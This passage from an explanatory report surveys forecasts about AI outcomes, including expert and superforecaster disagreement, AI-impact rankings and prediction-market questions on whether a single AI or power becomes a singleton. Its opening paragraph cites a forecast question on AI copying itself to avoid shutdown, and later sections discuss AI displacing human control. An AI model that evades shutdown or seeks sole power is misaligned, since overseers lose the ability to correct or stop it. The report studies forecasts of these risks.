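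One of the best questions for reducing disagreement between the groups was whether testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median date of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450. The worried group put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 40 percent, and the sceptics put it at 30 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same resistance to persuasion in an earlier tournament, where specialists and superforecasters discussed existential risks for four months, with incentives to share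 their best arguments, and neither side changed the other's views much.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey conducted in April and May 2026, asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale of technologies, which comes close to asking which past case AI resembles.

| Comparable to | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
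| Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| Farming | 24% | 23% |
| The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Both groups ranked AI higher than they had nine months earlier, and the superforecasters moved further. The question was about the size of AI's impact, so someone could choose the rise of humans as their answer and still expect power to stay divided.

Even so, the experts' answers can serve as rough weights. If the chance of one ruler is 83 percent when AI resembles the rise of humans, 17 percent when it resembles farming and 1 percent otherwise, the weighted total is about 14 percent. Two-thirds of that comes from the 11 percent the experts gave to the rise of humans. Replacing the 83 percent with 50, because humans never acted as one, lowers the total to 10 percent.

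### Forecasts of a single ruler

A few forecasting sites have asked directly about unipolar outcomes.

| Question | Date | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will transformative AI result in a singleton? | October 2024 | 50% | 54 |
| The same question | November 2025 | 33% | 59 |
| Will a single AI company dominate the world economy five years after AI matches humans? | October 2024 | 7% | 32 |
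| Will there be only one superintelligence until it is more powerful than any single government? | April 2025 | 64% | A small group |

The first question is *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023), from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. In 2024 it listed a forecast of 50 percent with a range of 17 to 74 percent, so its users disagreed widely. The fall to 33 percent is hard to interpret because so few people took part that a handful of revised forecasts might be enough to cause it.

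The 7 percent forecast is the median for another Metaculus question, *will a single AI company dominate the world economy*. The mean was 14 percent because some users gave much higher figures. In the same month, the forecast for the singleton question was 50 percent. The two forecasts can be consistent, since a singleton could be a government, an AI that no company controls or a body created by treaty, and it could also form more than five years later. But different people answered the two questions, so the gap may exist only because the groups had different opinions.

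The 64 percent comes from *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, a play-money prediction market. The market's condition is easier to meet than Bostrom's definition of a singleton, because an AI could be stronger than any one government and still lose to several of them together. In the comments, traders disagreed about whether two systems, each superhuman in a different field, should count as two superintelligences.

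A single probability can also hide a change over time. One respondent to a survey of people who work on AI alignment expected fierce competition among many AIs at first, then either one winner or closer cooperation in the long run, and averaged the predictions for the two periods. Someone who was sure that power would be divided until 2060 and united afterwards might give the same answer as someone who had no idea. Metaculus does not plan to settle its singleton question until 2050, so nobody can yet check which of these forecasters has the better method.
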